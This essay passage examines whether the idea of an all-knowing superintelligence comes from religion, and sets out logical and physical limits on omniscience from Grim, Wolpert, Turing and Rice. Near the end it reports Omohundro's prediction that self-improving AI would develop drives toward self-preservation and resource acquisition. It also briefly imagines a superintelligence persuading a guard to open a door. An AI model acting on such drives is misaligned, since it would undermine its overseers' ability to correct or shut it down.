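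Moravec's forecast resembles Revelation even in its order of events. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem replaces the old world. Moravec expects robots to give people a life of ease first, and minds to leave biology behind only later. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, think the influence is obvious. A shared two-stage sequence is certainly better evidence of influence than a shared happy ending. But Moravec could have arrived at this order without Revelation. A robot that does housework is easier to build than a machine that can hold a human mind, so a forecaster would naturally put it first.

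Geraci's most interesting argument for descent is a comparison with Japan. If religion shapes how people picture machines, a country with different religions should picture them differently. In Shinto, sacred power (*kami*) can reside in trees, rivers and man-made objects. When Japanese factories began to install industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential for buddhahood. In these traditions a robot can be sacred as it is, without people having to leave their bodies and move into computers.

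The contrast is suggestive, but it rests on one country, and Japan differs from the United States in much besides religion. Geraci admits that scholars have no idea how India's religious traditions, for example, might affect robotics there. He also grants that nobody could have predicted from ancient Christianity that people would want to upload their minds. His case makes it likely that some of the picture, especially the promise of resurrection, comes from Christianity, but it doesn't show how much.

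Geraci thinks the religious promises matter "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions", because they affect what governments fund and what the public will accept. He doesn't claim that the arguments for superintelligence depend on them. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology bill, for instance, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on the first graduate programme at Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found. In a survey Geraci ran, 30% of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one book making such promises. But when he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, many of the people building robots there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before.

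### Singler's fieldwork and Ali's objection

The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied secular communities that hold such hopes and fears. She attended a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university, where speakers hoped that technology would end suffering and death. She also followed LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, where 84% of those who answered a 2016 survey question about religion held no religious views. According to Geraci and Robinson, she argues that anxiety is at the root of both the hope and the fear.

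The society behind the conference wanted a single rule to guide all other ethical decisions. Singler suggested to some of those present that their search sounded rather like talk of a deity, which they strongly denied. Their denial is weak evidence, because people can pick up an idea without knowing where it came from. Only about 30% of respondents to the LessWrong survey came from families without religion, so most could easily have absorbed religious ideas at home. But anxiety isn't evidence of religious influence in particular, since people also worry about secular matters, such as interest rates when they have a mortgage, sometimes with good reason.

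In *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”* (2019), Syed Mustafa Ali, who lectures in computing at the Open University, objects that Geraci leaves out race, colonialism and most of the history of Islam. He asks who "we" are when Geraci writes about "our traditionally religious concerns". He points out that the people who make these forecasts are mostly white, male and Western, and that the body they want to leave behind includes the skin, by which other people have been sorted into races. Ali also traces Western apocalyptic thought back to the Crusades. The twelfth-century monk Joachim of Fiore identified Saladin, the Muslim ruler who captured Jerusalem, as an Antichrist. Columbus later held views that came from Joachim and saw himself as committed to freeing Jerusalem.

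Ali concludes that talk of existential risk from AI may be a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for preserving white dominance when other people challenge it. Geraci and Robinson welcome his criticism as powerful, and it does give the idea a longer and uglier history. But to show that this talk is a strategy, Ali would need evidence of what the people who warn about AI are trying to achieve, or at least of who gains when others believe them. Even if their warnings are self-serving, they could still be accurate.

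### Apocalypse is not omniscience

Geraci's three features concern alienation, a new world and new bodies, not knowledge. Apocalyptic writers assumed that God knew how history would end, but they were writing about rescue. It was mainly philosophers such as Boethius and Aquinas who worked out what complete knowledge would involve, by asking how a perfect being would know things.

People can inherit the idea of an apocalypse without the idea of an all-knowing being, or the reverse. In Norse myth the world burns and a green Earth rises from the sea, but Odin is not omniscient, since he had to give up an eye to gain wisdom. Jains believe that human beings can become omniscient but expect no last judgement. Geraci comes closest to discussing omniscience when he reports the prediction that uploaded minds would learn everything they desire to learn and turn the cosmos into an enormous thinking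 computer. So he could be completely right about the apocalypse and still have explained very little about where the picture of an all-knowing machine comes from.

The picture of an all-knowing machine may have reached AI engineers more directly through science fiction than through theology. The University of Chicago Divinity School notes that omniscient digital deities began to appear in the genre in the 1950s. One of them is AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*. An AI engineer is far more likely to have read Ellison than Boethius, and Good advised readers of his paper on ultraintelligent machines to take science fiction seriously. But the novelists also drew their gods from earlier sources, so the picture may still have begun in theology.

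Critics also account for some of the talk of omniscience. Maréchal uses the word to describe what SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, offered investors when it went public in June 2026. But she then compares these beings only with people, saying they would surpass the intellect, knowledge and wisdom of any individual, or possibly of all humanity combined. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a computer scientist and a philosopher, likewise describe artificial general intelligence as a "presumably all-knowing system", although the usual definition requires only that it can do what people can.

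Insiders disagree about how seriously their colleagues take such language, perhaps because they know different people. In *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (2026), Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Amodei at Anthropic, reports a running joke at parties that AI researchers are "building God". She says that nobody she has met means it literally, and she rejects the idea that researchers are filling a gap left by lost faith. But Rayan Krishnan, who runs a company that tests AI models, told *The New Yorker* that people say without irony that they are "looking to build a machine god", a remark quoted in Creative Good's *The cult* (2026).

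### What recent critics take to follow

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in Cork, mostly uses theology as a comparison. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he says that early writers on AI risk produced a scholastic philosophy for something that didn't exist, with careful classifications and clever paradoxes but hardly any data. He grants that this work clarified questions about control and long-term risk.

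O'Sullivan's conclusion is political. He thinks predictions of a machine god help AI companies attract money and avoid democratic control, and draw attention away from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers managed by an algorithm. He wants workers and citizens to have a say in how others use AI on them. None of this requires superintelligence to be a religious idea. A company could exploit a secular forecast in the same way, and he says his proposals don't depend on whether such a machine ever arrives. His complaint about missing data does challenge the arguments themselves, but it doesn't rely on the comparison with theology either.

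Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, gives better examples of literal belief. When Levandowski revived his church in 2023, he spoke of things that can "see everything, be everywhere, know everything". Epstein also counts Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who didn't help build it, as a kind of hell.

Epstein argues that humans evolved such patterns to deal with their anxieties about life, death and the future. This supports the claim that ideas about superintelligence resemble religious ones, but makes it harder to prove that they came from religion. If anxious people everywhere imagine gods, atheist programmers didn't need Christianity to imagine one. Epstein's conclusions are mainly advice that people should care for one another, build institutions worth passing on and accept that they will die. Someone could follow this advice and still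 expect a superintelligence by the end of the decade.

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue instead that the values behind the race to build general AI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They gave the name TESCREAL to a group of overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The movements' ideas range from the hope of transcending the human body to the view that influencing the distant future is a moral priority. One link between these movements and eugenics is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was an outspoken supporter of eugenics.

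Torres also calls the bundle a "secular religion" in an interview for Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). It promises immortality, a paradise without suffering and even resurrection for people who have their bodies frozen. Torres, who grew up in an evangelical church, once embraced transhumanism and says that it filled "a religion-shaped hole". This is first-hand evidence that one person moved from religion to transhumanism for partly religious reasons, but it doesn't show that others did.

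The philosopher Seth Lazar objects that the TESCREAL account is highly polemical and ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Ozy Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, questions in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* whether the label is informative. Brennan also complained to Religion News Service about being lumped together with Andreessen. As Brennan sees it, Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many people who worry about AI expect it either to kill everyone or to make them immortal. Torres regards this as a dispute within a single movement. Brennan concedes some of that, remarking that Lutherans hate nothing so much as a different kind of Lutheran. But the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do, and tracing the origins of the two views can't settle it.

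The paper's practical recommendation is that researchers should build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. This is probably the strongest part of the paper, and it doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. Engineers can test whether a program reads X-rays accurately because they know what it is supposed to do, but they can't write a complete test for a system that is supposed to do everything.

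Cegłowski's best objections don't depend on religion. He argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that someone can keep increasing, and that being clever doesn't always help. For example, he says Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier. A superintelligence might still get the cat into the carrier by building a robot to pick it up.

### Replies to the charge

The standard reply is that where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who later gave the Big Bang its name, disliked the theory partly because it resembled Genesis. But in 1965 astronomers reported faint radiation coming from every part of the sky, which the theory could explain but Hoyle's rival theory could not easily explain. This evidence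 supported the theory whether or not Lemaître's faith had helped him think of it.

Another reply is that people could have reached the picture without religion. Even if nobody had ever believed in God, someone could imagine giving a weather forecaster better instruments and faster arithmetic until no errors remained. The result would be Laplace's intellect. Physicists do much the same when they imagine a surface without friction. Logical omniscience also has a secular origin, in the logicians' standard model of knowledge. O'Sullivan's own history of superintelligence runs through the military think tank RAND, Alan Turing, John von Neumann and Good, and includes no theologians.

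The secular route shows that religion wasn't necessary, but religion may still have had an influence. Laplace's wording echoes Boethius, and probability theory owes something to clergymen. Thomas Bayes was a minister, and so was Richard Price, who published Bayes's famous essay in 1763 and thought it could help to prove that God exists.

Improving a forecaster gives you a machine that knows more and more, but not one that loves you, judges the dead or rewards its early believers. As a rough test, when a writer adds features like these without a separate argument for them, the picture is much more likely to come from religion than from the idea of a better forecaster.

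Some defenders make the same charge against the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that vocal critics of technology such as Gebru and Torres mostly draw on earlier thought with religious assumptions, even if they don't realize it. Perhaps they do, but religious ancestry doesn't refute the critics if it doesn't refute the people who predict superintelligence. The reply therefore works only against a critic who thinks religious ancestry is enough to refute a view.

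### A risk researcher's answer

Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas and visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, takes the charge more seriously than most people who work on AI risk. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, he accepts that Western talk about superintelligence has Christian echoes, and places the charge in an older argument between two German philosophers. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that the modern idea of progress was illegitimate because it was only the Christian hope for the end of history in secular form. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people developed the idea partly because the end kept failing to arrive, and they began to see history as something they were making themselves.

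Blumenberg thought that Christianity had left behind questions rather than answers. Christianity had taught people to expect an account of where history was going, so they expanded the modest idea that knowledge accumulates until it seemed to provide one.

Moynihan finds several inheritances of this kind in debates about AI, and unlike Geraci he discusses omnipotence and omniscience. Late medieval theologians distinguished what God has chosen to do from the far wider range of things God could do. Moynihan compares this to the difference between an aligned superintelligence, whose goals suit human beings, and an unaligned one. The parallel is weak evidence that the AI idea came from theology, because people also distinguish what something does from what it could do in ordinary cases, such as when they deal with a large dog.

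Moynihan is more convincing about people's hopes for AI. He suspects that some people expect an aligned AI to be "functionally omniscient" and therefore to give the best answer to every problem, end disagreement and end history. He regards this as a leftover from theology, and thinks history will continue as long as there are reasoning beings to revise their views. He says he may have overreached in a similar way at the end of his 2020 book on human extinction.

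Moynihan doesn't think the same reasoning justifies dismissing the fear of extinction. An apocalypse, he says, fulfills the moral order of the universe, whereas after an extinction the universe carries on without anyone in it who cares about morality. A religious writer has reasons to expect a meaningful end, while someone who fears extinction is predicting a meaningless one. Moynihan concludes that the religious echoes should make people careful about how they frame the risks, but that the risks are real.

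### When an origin does count against a belief

Showing where a belief came from sometimes undermines it. If you believe it is four o'clock because the clock on the wall shows four, and then learn that the clock stopped last week, you have lost your reason for the belief. You shouldn't conclude that it isn't four o'clock, but you need to look at another clock.

Bayes's theorem shows why. Let B be the fact that someone holds a belief, and let T be the claim that the belief is true. Then

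P(T | B) / P(not T | B) = [P(B | T) / P(B | not T)] × [P(T) / P(not T)].

Suppose a woman expects machines to become all-knowing because she grew up with stories about an all-knowing mind, and she would expect this whether or not machines could do it. Her belief is equally likely in either case, so it doesn't change the odds that they can. The same is true of a million people who believe it because they grew up with the same stories.

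Pointing out that a belief follows a religious pattern undermines it only if the process that produced the belief would have produced it even if it were false, and there is no other good reason to hold it. A critic who points to the pattern has a fair case against someone who predicts that a superintelligence will settle every moral dispute and whose only reason is that it will be superintelligent. The same criticism doesn't refute Good's argument, because Good gave a reason. He argued that designing machines is one of the things a sufficiently intelligent machine could do better than people, and anyone who disagrees has to say what is wrong with that reason.

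The test is therefore whether an argument depends on the picture of an all-knowing god. History can suggest where to look, since a borrowed idea may be replacing a missing premise, but only examining the argument can establish whether the premise is missing. For example, the claim that a superintelligence could talk a guard into opening a door is plausible if the system knows much more than the guard about persuasion, and omniscience would add little. But knowing more than the guard isn't enough to support the claim that no guard could ever keep a secret from it, because the guard may have written nothing down and told no one.

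## What logic rules out, and for whom

If nothing can know every truth, any argument that relies on an all-knowing machine fails, however good machines become. The philosopher Patrick Grim has argued since the 1980s that omniscience is impossible, even for God. The physicist David Wolpert has proved a narrower result about predictors that are part of the world they predict, and in 1936 Alan Turing proved a limit on what computers can compute. All three used diagonal arguments, which take any supposedly complete list or perfect predictor and construct an item that it misses or gets wrong. The results differ in what they assume and to whom they apply.

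### Grim and the set of all truths

Suppose there were only three truths: that snow is white, that Paris is in France and that seven is a prime number. You can collect these into sets in eight ways, because each truth can be in or out and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The eight include the empty set and the set of all three:

{ }, {snow}, {Paris}, {seven}, {snow, Paris}, {snow, seven}, {Paris, seven}, {snow, Paris, seven}

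There is a further truth about each of these sets. For example, {snow, Paris} contains the truth about snow, and {seven} doesn't. These eight truths are all different, since each is about a different set, and none is among the original three, so there are more than three truths. Adding the eight makes eleven, but eleven truths form 2^11, or 2,048, sets, and there is a truth about each of those as well.

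So far this shows only that there are infinitely many truths, and an infinite mind might still know them all. Grim (1988), in *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth*, went further by using a theorem of the nineteenth-century mathematician Georg Cantor, who proved that every set, finite or infinite, has more subsets than members. Since there is a separate truth about each subset, there are more truths than members in any set, so no set contains all truths. Grim argued that whatever an omniscient being knew would form a set of all truths, and concluded that no such being can exist.

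Lampert and Waldrop, in *Grim Variations*, set out a version of the proof that takes only a few lines and doesn't rely on Cantor's theorem:

1. Suppose that T is the set of all truths.
2. For every subset P of T there is a truth about P, such as the truth that everything in P is true. Call it p(P). Different subsets have different truths.
3. Some of these truths belong to the subset they are about. The truth that everything in T is true belongs to T, for instance. Others don't, such as the truth that everything in {snow} is true, because the only member of {snow} is about snow. Let R be the set of all those that don't.
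4. R is a subset of T, so there is a truth about it, p(R).
5. If p(R) is not in R, then it doesn't belong to the subset it is about, so it is in R after all.
6. If p(R) is in R, then it doesn't belong to the subset it is about. That subset is R, because no other subset has the same truth, so p(R) is not in R.
7. Both possibilities lead to a contradiction, so there is no set T.

The proof assumes that every subset has its own truth, which is hard to deny. To reach his conclusion about God, Grim also had to assume that if someone knows every truth, those truths form a set.

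### Plantinga's reply

Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher and a theist, rejected that second assumption. *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (Plantinga and Grim, 1993) contains the letters in which he and Grim argued about it. Plantinga agrees that there is probably no set of all truths, but he asks why God should need one. To call God omniscient is to say of each truth that God knows it, which doesn't require the truths to form a set. Mathematicians likewise prove things about every set, although no set contains all sets. Wierenga's definition of omniscience doesn't mention a set of truths either, so Grim's original argument doesn't refute it.

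Grim replied that logicians explain the word "every" by specifying a set of things for it to range over. If there is no set of all propositions, then "every proposition" has no clear meaning, at least "within any logic we have". Plantinga thinks this reverses the order of explanation, because logicians say that "everything is F" is true when every member of the set is F, which already uses the word "every".

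Grim also rebuilt the argument without sets. If some property belonged to all truths and to nothing else, we could pair each truth that has it with a property of truths. One property of truths, D, is that of being a truth that lacks the property paired with it. No truth can be paired with D, because that truth would have D if and only if it lacked D. Every pairing therefore leaves a property out, so there are more properties than truths that have the supposed property. But there is at least one truth about each property, for example that it is a property. So some truths must lack the supposed property of all truths.

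Plantinga denies that a property like D always exists. If you pair every property with itself, D becomes the property of not applying to itself. No such property can exist, because it would apply to itself if and only if it didn't. Philosophers therefore already knew that some descriptions of this form pick out no property. Grim answers that D is at least a description, and there is a truth about every description too, so he can run the argument again with descriptions. This reply is weaker than it looks, because you can number the descriptions that people could write down 1, 2, 3 and so on, which makes them only the smallest kind of infinity. Grim needs descriptions that exist whether or not anyone could write them, and a critic who doubts that D exists will doubt that those descriptions exist too.

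Plantinga's cleverest objection is that Grim's position refutes itself. Grim seems to conclude that no proposition is about all propositions, but that conclusion is itself a proposition about all propositions, so if it is true, it doesn't exist. No sound argument can lead to it either, because the argument would need a premise about all propositions, and the conclusion implies that there is no such premise. Grim called this "a beautiful and deep piece of work" and retreated to a more modest position, in which he would assert nothing general but, if anyone proposed a particular being as omniscient, would show that there was a truth it didn't know. Plantinga replied that even this argument uses premises that couldn't exist unless some propositions were about all propositions. They ended the exchange there without agreeing.

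Plantinga seems to have the stronger position in this exchange, though he admits it has a drawback. He has to say that some descriptions that look clear refer to nothing, and his only rule for telling which ones is to give up whichever premise is least obvious. But if Grim is right, the same problem affects any claim about all propositions, including the claim that no proposition is both true and false. Grim agrees that the problem isn't limited to theology.

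### Grim's argument since 1993

In *Problems with Omniscience*, Grim still holds that omniscience is impossible, but considers whether a new logic could make it possible. He and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher have studied "plena", imagined collections that have at least as many members as sub-collections. Ordinary logic rules them out. To allow them, one would have to accept propositions that are neither true nor false, propositions that are both, or perhaps some of each. Grim thinks such changes would do more damage, even to theology, than giving up omniscience.

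*Truth without truths* (Catterson 2023) defends omniscience by denying that anyone can count truths. We can count some things, such as dogs, but only measure others, such as water. Each half of a cup of water is also water, and so on, so nobody can say how many waters are in the cup. Catterson thinks truth is more like water than like dogs. If so, there is no number of truths, the objection from Cantor's theorem doesn't apply, and God knows one undivided whole. This is close to Aquinas's view that God sees everything together rather than one item after another.

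Catterson has a religious reason for wanting there to be a totality of truths. Many theologians think that God compared complete possible worlds before creating this one, and that judging which world is best takes more than adding up judgements about each world's parts. On Plantinga's account, God knows each truth, but this doesn't guarantee a totality for him to judge. Catterson also shows that it wouldn't help to say that God knows facts directly rather than truths about them. There is a fact about every set of facts, so Grim could repeat his argument with facts.

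The comparison with water has a problem, however. You can divide water in many ways, but two full bottles are still two bottles. Similarly, the truth about {snow} and the truth about {Paris} seem to be two truths, even if you could divide the rest of reality however you liked. Grim's argument uses only truths like these, one for each set. Catterson has to explain why they don't count as separate, and that seems harder than explaining why a landscape doesn't divide into a definite number of truths.

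Some theologians limit what God knows, for instance to the truths that he could know, which they say don't include what people will freely choose tomorrow. Lampert and Waldrop show that this doesn't avoid the puzzle, because it arises even for trivial identities, such as 2 = 2. For any set P of these, there is another trivial identity, P = P, and the steps of the proof then show that there is no set of all trivial identities. A being that knew every trivial identity would therefore face the puzzle even if it knew nothing about what happens in the world. Lampert and Waldrop don't decide whether Grim's argument succeeds, but they conclude that whatever is wrong comes from perfect logic and not from how much God knows.

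If they are right, the puzzle affects logical omniscience as well as omniscience. It doesn't affect the logicians' standard model, which represents a statement by the situations in which it is true. Both 2 = 2 and P = P are true in every situation, so in the model they are the same statement, and there are no separate truths to count. The puzzle does affect a mind that has a separate piece of knowledge about every set.

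Grim has another argument that doesn't use sets. Consider the sentence "God does not believe that this sentence is true." If it is true, there is a truth that God doesn't believe. If it is false, God believes something false. Many logicians would reply that such sentences state nothing, or that truth comes in levels and no sentence can talk about truth at its own level. Grim answers in *Problems with Omniscience* that if truth comes in levels, nobody can talk about all truths at once, so nobody can say that God is omniscient. But the sentence can name anyone. If you say "My neighbour does not believe that this sentence is true", you can correctly believe it and your neighbour can't, which doesn't seem to show that your neighbour lacks intelligence.

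### Wolpert's inference devices

Someone who thinks that self-referring sentences state nothing can dismiss Grim's sentence, but a question about whether a lamp will be on at noon is harder to dismiss. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) showed that a predictor inside the world can be unable to answer such a question correctly. He called the predictor an inference device, and his definition also covers anything that observes, remembers or controls.

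*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert 2017) gives a simpler account of the mathematics. Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that its laws allow. A device is a pair of functions, X and Y. For each history u, X(u) is the device's setup, which includes the question someone asks it and any data or programs it has. Y(u) is its conclusion, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. The device must give each answer in at least one history.

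Now let Γ be some feature of the world, such as the weather at noon. The device *infers* Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can have, there is a setup x that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is it γ?" In other words, in every history u with X(u) = x,

Y(u) = 1 if Γ(u) = γ, and Y(u) = −1 if not.

Under Wolpert's generous definition, a device gets credit even for answers it gets right by accident, so lacking deep understanding is not enough to make it fail.

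No device can infer its own conclusion. If Γ is Y, then −1 is one of the values of Γ, so the device would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is your answer no?" In every history u with that setup, Y(u) would have to be 1 when it is −1 and −1 when it is 1, which is impossible.

An engineer could wire a lamp to a forecasting computer so that the lamp comes on at noon if the computer has answered "no" and stays off if it has answered "yes". If she asks the computer at eleven whether the lamp will be on at noon, either answer will make itself false. But a child who has heard the answer and knows about the wiring can correctly predict whether the lamp will be on.

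The argument doesn't need the lamp. In classical physics, two different states of the universe never develop into the same one, so the state at noon always carries some trace of what the computer answered at eleven. Wolpert takes all the states in which the computer answers "yes", follows them forward to noon, and asks it whether the universe's state at noon will be outside that group. The computer can't answer correctly. He points out that this would be true even in a finite universe without chaos, and even if the device could do things that no computer can. Adding a second device for the questions the first gets wrong, and an overseer to choose between them, doesn't help. The combination is itself a single device that gives an answer, so the same argument applies to it.

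### Alice and Bob

Wolpert's other theorem is about two devices. He calls them distinguishable if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other, so that neither controls which question the other has to answer. At most one of two distinguishable devices can infer the other.

In his example, someone asks Bob, "Is Alice thinking yes?" At the same time, someone asks Alice, "Is Bob *not* thinking yes?" Only four outcomes are possible.

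| Bob answers | Alice answers | Who is right |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Bob |
| yes | no | Alice |
| no | yes | Alice |
| no | no | Bob |

Bob is right when their answers match, and Alice is right when they differ, so one of them is always wrong, however clever they are and however long they think. This proves the theorem by contradiction. If Alice and Bob could infer each other, each would have a setup that guaranteed a correct answer to this question. Since they are distinguishable, the two setups could occur together, and then both answers would have to be correct, which is impossible.

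Wolpert also gives an example that uses a grid. Every square holds a purple particle and a yellow one, each pointing up or down. The purple device can choose a row, the yellow device can choose a column, and each device's conclusion is the direction of the particle of its own color. The purple device can infer the yellow one if the two particles always match in one row and never match in another. To infer the purple device, the yellow one would need a column where they always match and another where they never do. But the row where they always match crosses the column where they never match, and the particles in that square can't both match and differ, so at most one device can infer the other. Two rows and two columns are enough to show this, so the result doesn't depend on infinity or a shortage of computing power.

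One device can still infer another, as long as the other doesn't infer it back. In a group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the rest. Wolpert combines this with a related result, that no two devices can fully emulate each other, and calls the pair, "somewhat tongue in cheek", a monotheism theorem. A device that can infer all the rest may not exist, and if it does, it still can't infer its own conclusion.

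### Guarantees and accuracy

The theorems are about guaranteed correctness. A forecaster that is wrong about one lamp can be right about every other lamp in the city. Wolpert himself says the limits are often irrelevant, because people usually want to know about particular things, not every function a mathematician could define.

He also worked out what happens when devices only have to be right most of the time. He scores their accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a coin toss. In his example, two distinguishable devices can infer each other with scores that are both as close to 1 as you like. If you choose the probabilities so that each scores about 0.98, the conflicting questions come up together only about 4% of the time, and both devices can be right the rest of the time.

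Mutual prediction is much harder if the conflicting questions come up often. Wolpert proves that if chance picks one of two setups for each device, separately and with even odds, the product of their scores can't exceed 1/4. Both devices could score 1/2, for example, by always getting one question right and guessing the answer to the other. This limits how well two independent predictors can predict each other when neither can count on easy questions, but it doesn't prevent one from predicting the other extremely well.

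One reply to Wolpert is that a sensible machine would refuse to answer. The computer could print "The lamp will be on if I say no", which is true and shows that it understands the situation. It might also work out privately that it is going to print "yes" and that the lamp will therefore be off. Wolpert's model allows neither, because a device must conclude yes or no, and the question is about whatever counts as its conclusion. If the engineer could wire the lamp to the computer's private conclusion, the puzzle would return. A machine allowed to stay silent can avoid being wrong, but it still hasn't predicted whether the lamp will be on.

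Another reply is that Laplace never put his intellect inside the universe. An intellect that watched from outside, and whose thoughts were not part of any history of the world, would not be an inference device. Wolpert claims only that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense", and even that may be unfair, since Laplace introduced the intellect to explain what people lack.

### Turing and Rice

Some computer programs eventually stop, while others run for ever. Suppose someone wrote a program H that could always tell correctly whether any given program would stop on any given input. A programmer could then write a program D, which takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. D then runs for ever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops if H predicts that it would run for ever. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite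 of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D. This contradiction proves Turing's halting theorem, that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop.

In the early 1950s the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result on the halting problem to nearly everything people want to know about what programs do. Rice's theorem is that if a question about a program's behaviour has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no program can answer it correctly for all programs. One such question is whether a program ever prints a 7. If you had a checker that could always answer it, you could find out whether any program p stops by writing a new program that runs p with its output hidden and then prints a 7. The new program prints a 7 exactly when p stops, so your checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can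 do.

Turing's proof doesn't strictly apply to a real computer, because a real computer has limited memory. A machine with n bits of memory and no outside input has only 2^n possible states, so within 2^n steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat forever. In principle, a larger machine could run the program for that long and see which happens. But this is impractical even for 300 bits, less than a line of text, which have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. The more useful reply is that nobody needs a checker that works for every program. Anyone can see that the program "print 7" prints a 7, and engineers can write longer programs in a style that makes them easy to check.

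Kurt Gödel found a closely related limit in 1931. Grim explains it by imagining an ideal knower whose basic beliefs a program could list and that draws every conclusion that follows from them. If the knower's beliefs are consistent and include basic arithmetic, it misses some truth of arithmetic, however much biochemistry and physics it also knows. Adding the missing truth to its basic beliefs produces a new knower that misses a different one.

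Grim's knower has unlimited time to reason, so a faster computer wouldn't help it. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, adds chaos and argues that no computer-based agent can work out, for every possible environment, how far ahead its own forecasts are reliable. Ganguly only sketches the proof, so this result is much less secure than the Gödel and Turing theorems it builds on.

### God and the machine

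The three results apply to different knowers.

| Result | What it limits | A God outside the world | A machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim's argument | Any knower, if the argument is sound | Affected only if it is sound | Affected either way |
| Wolpert's theorems | Anything that is part of the universe | Not affected | Affected |
| Turing's and Rice's theorems | Anything that computes | Not affected | Affected |

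Grim's argument is about how many truths there are, not when anyone learns them, so being timeless doesn't help God against it. Plantinga's reply does help God, but it doesn't work for a machine. Plantinga and Grim both accept that no set contains every truth. The records in a computer's memory form a set, and so do all the sentences a program could ever print. So no machine could store or print every truth, even with the endless memory Tipler hoped for at the end of the universe.

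Wolpert's theorems apply only to something whose setup and conclusion are part of the world's history. The God of Boethius and Aquinas is outside that history, so his knowledge is not an event that anyone could build a device to respond to. Being outside the world matters more here than being outside time, because the proof makes no assumption about whether the answer comes before or after the event. But God loses this exemption if he announces a prediction, because the announcement is part of the world and people can react to it. In the Book of Jonah, the prophet tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days. They repent, and God spares it. An omniscient God could know what people would do after hearing any announcement and still have no yes-or-no prediction that he could truthfully give to someone determined to do the opposite.

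Turing's theorem limits anything that follows a program. It doesn't apply to Aquinas's God, who sees without working through steps whether a program will ever stop. If God knows everything by inference, as Mavrodes conjectures, the theorem would apply only if a program could carry out those inferences. Nobody has built a machine that does more than compute. If physics allows one, it might not be subject to Turing's theorem, but it would still be part of the universe, so Wolpert's theorems would apply to it.

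Cannon's superhuman creators are an intermediate case. They are outside the worlds they emulate, so Wolpert's theorems don't stop them from predicting what happens there, as long as they don't interfere. But if they run those worlds on computers, they can't have a general method for telling how every possible world turns out. They are also inside a universe of their own, where Wolpert's theorems apply to them as to everyone else.

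A machine therefore can't be omniscient, however Plantinga and Grim's dispute ends. If a conclusion about superintelligence requires a machine that knows every truth, or one that can answer every question about its surroundings without risk of error, the conclusion is about something that can't exist.

### How high the ceilings are

Machines could know vastly more than people despite these limits. Many mathematical problems are equivalent to asking whether a program will stop. For instance, a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it found one. Christian Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is equivalent to the claim that this program would run for ever. Turing's theorem means that no single program can settle every question of this kind, but it doesn't show that any particular famous problem is unsolvable.

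The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that month. The statement had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each step. The statement concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Mathematicians have long had quick ways to calculate the determinant of a larger table, but the new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

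The AI systems proved a limit on what calculation can do, even though every limit that Turing and Wolpert had proved applied to them. The same limits applied to the mathematicians who had worked on the problem for more than forty years without finding the proof. They too were inside the universe and had no general method for solving the halting problem.

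## Whether a machine could know itself completely

Some writers on self-improving AI have expected an advanced machine to be transparent to itself, because a program can be given a copy of its own code, while people can't read the wiring of their own brains. In its strongest form, the claim is that the machine would have the complete self-knowledge that theologians ascribed to God. The claim is usually narrower, and may mean that the machine has its full source code, can predict its own outputs, can prove its own reasoning sound, or knows its own values. A machine could have any one of these abilities and lack the rest.

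### Seed AI and Omohundro's drives

Around 2000 Yudkowsky began writing about "seed AI", a program designed to understand and change itself, and so get better at making further changes. He saw access to its own code as one of its main advantages over people, who can't inspect or edit their own neurons.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed the idea into a theory of how such machines would behave. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he asked whether a system would still do what its makers intended after many generations of self-improvement. He argued that self-improving systems converge on a design from economics that goes back to John von Neumann, in which a system has a utility function that gives every outcome a number and chooses the action with the highest expected number. He also predicted that such systems would have drives towards efficiency,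 self-preservation, acquiring resources and creativity.

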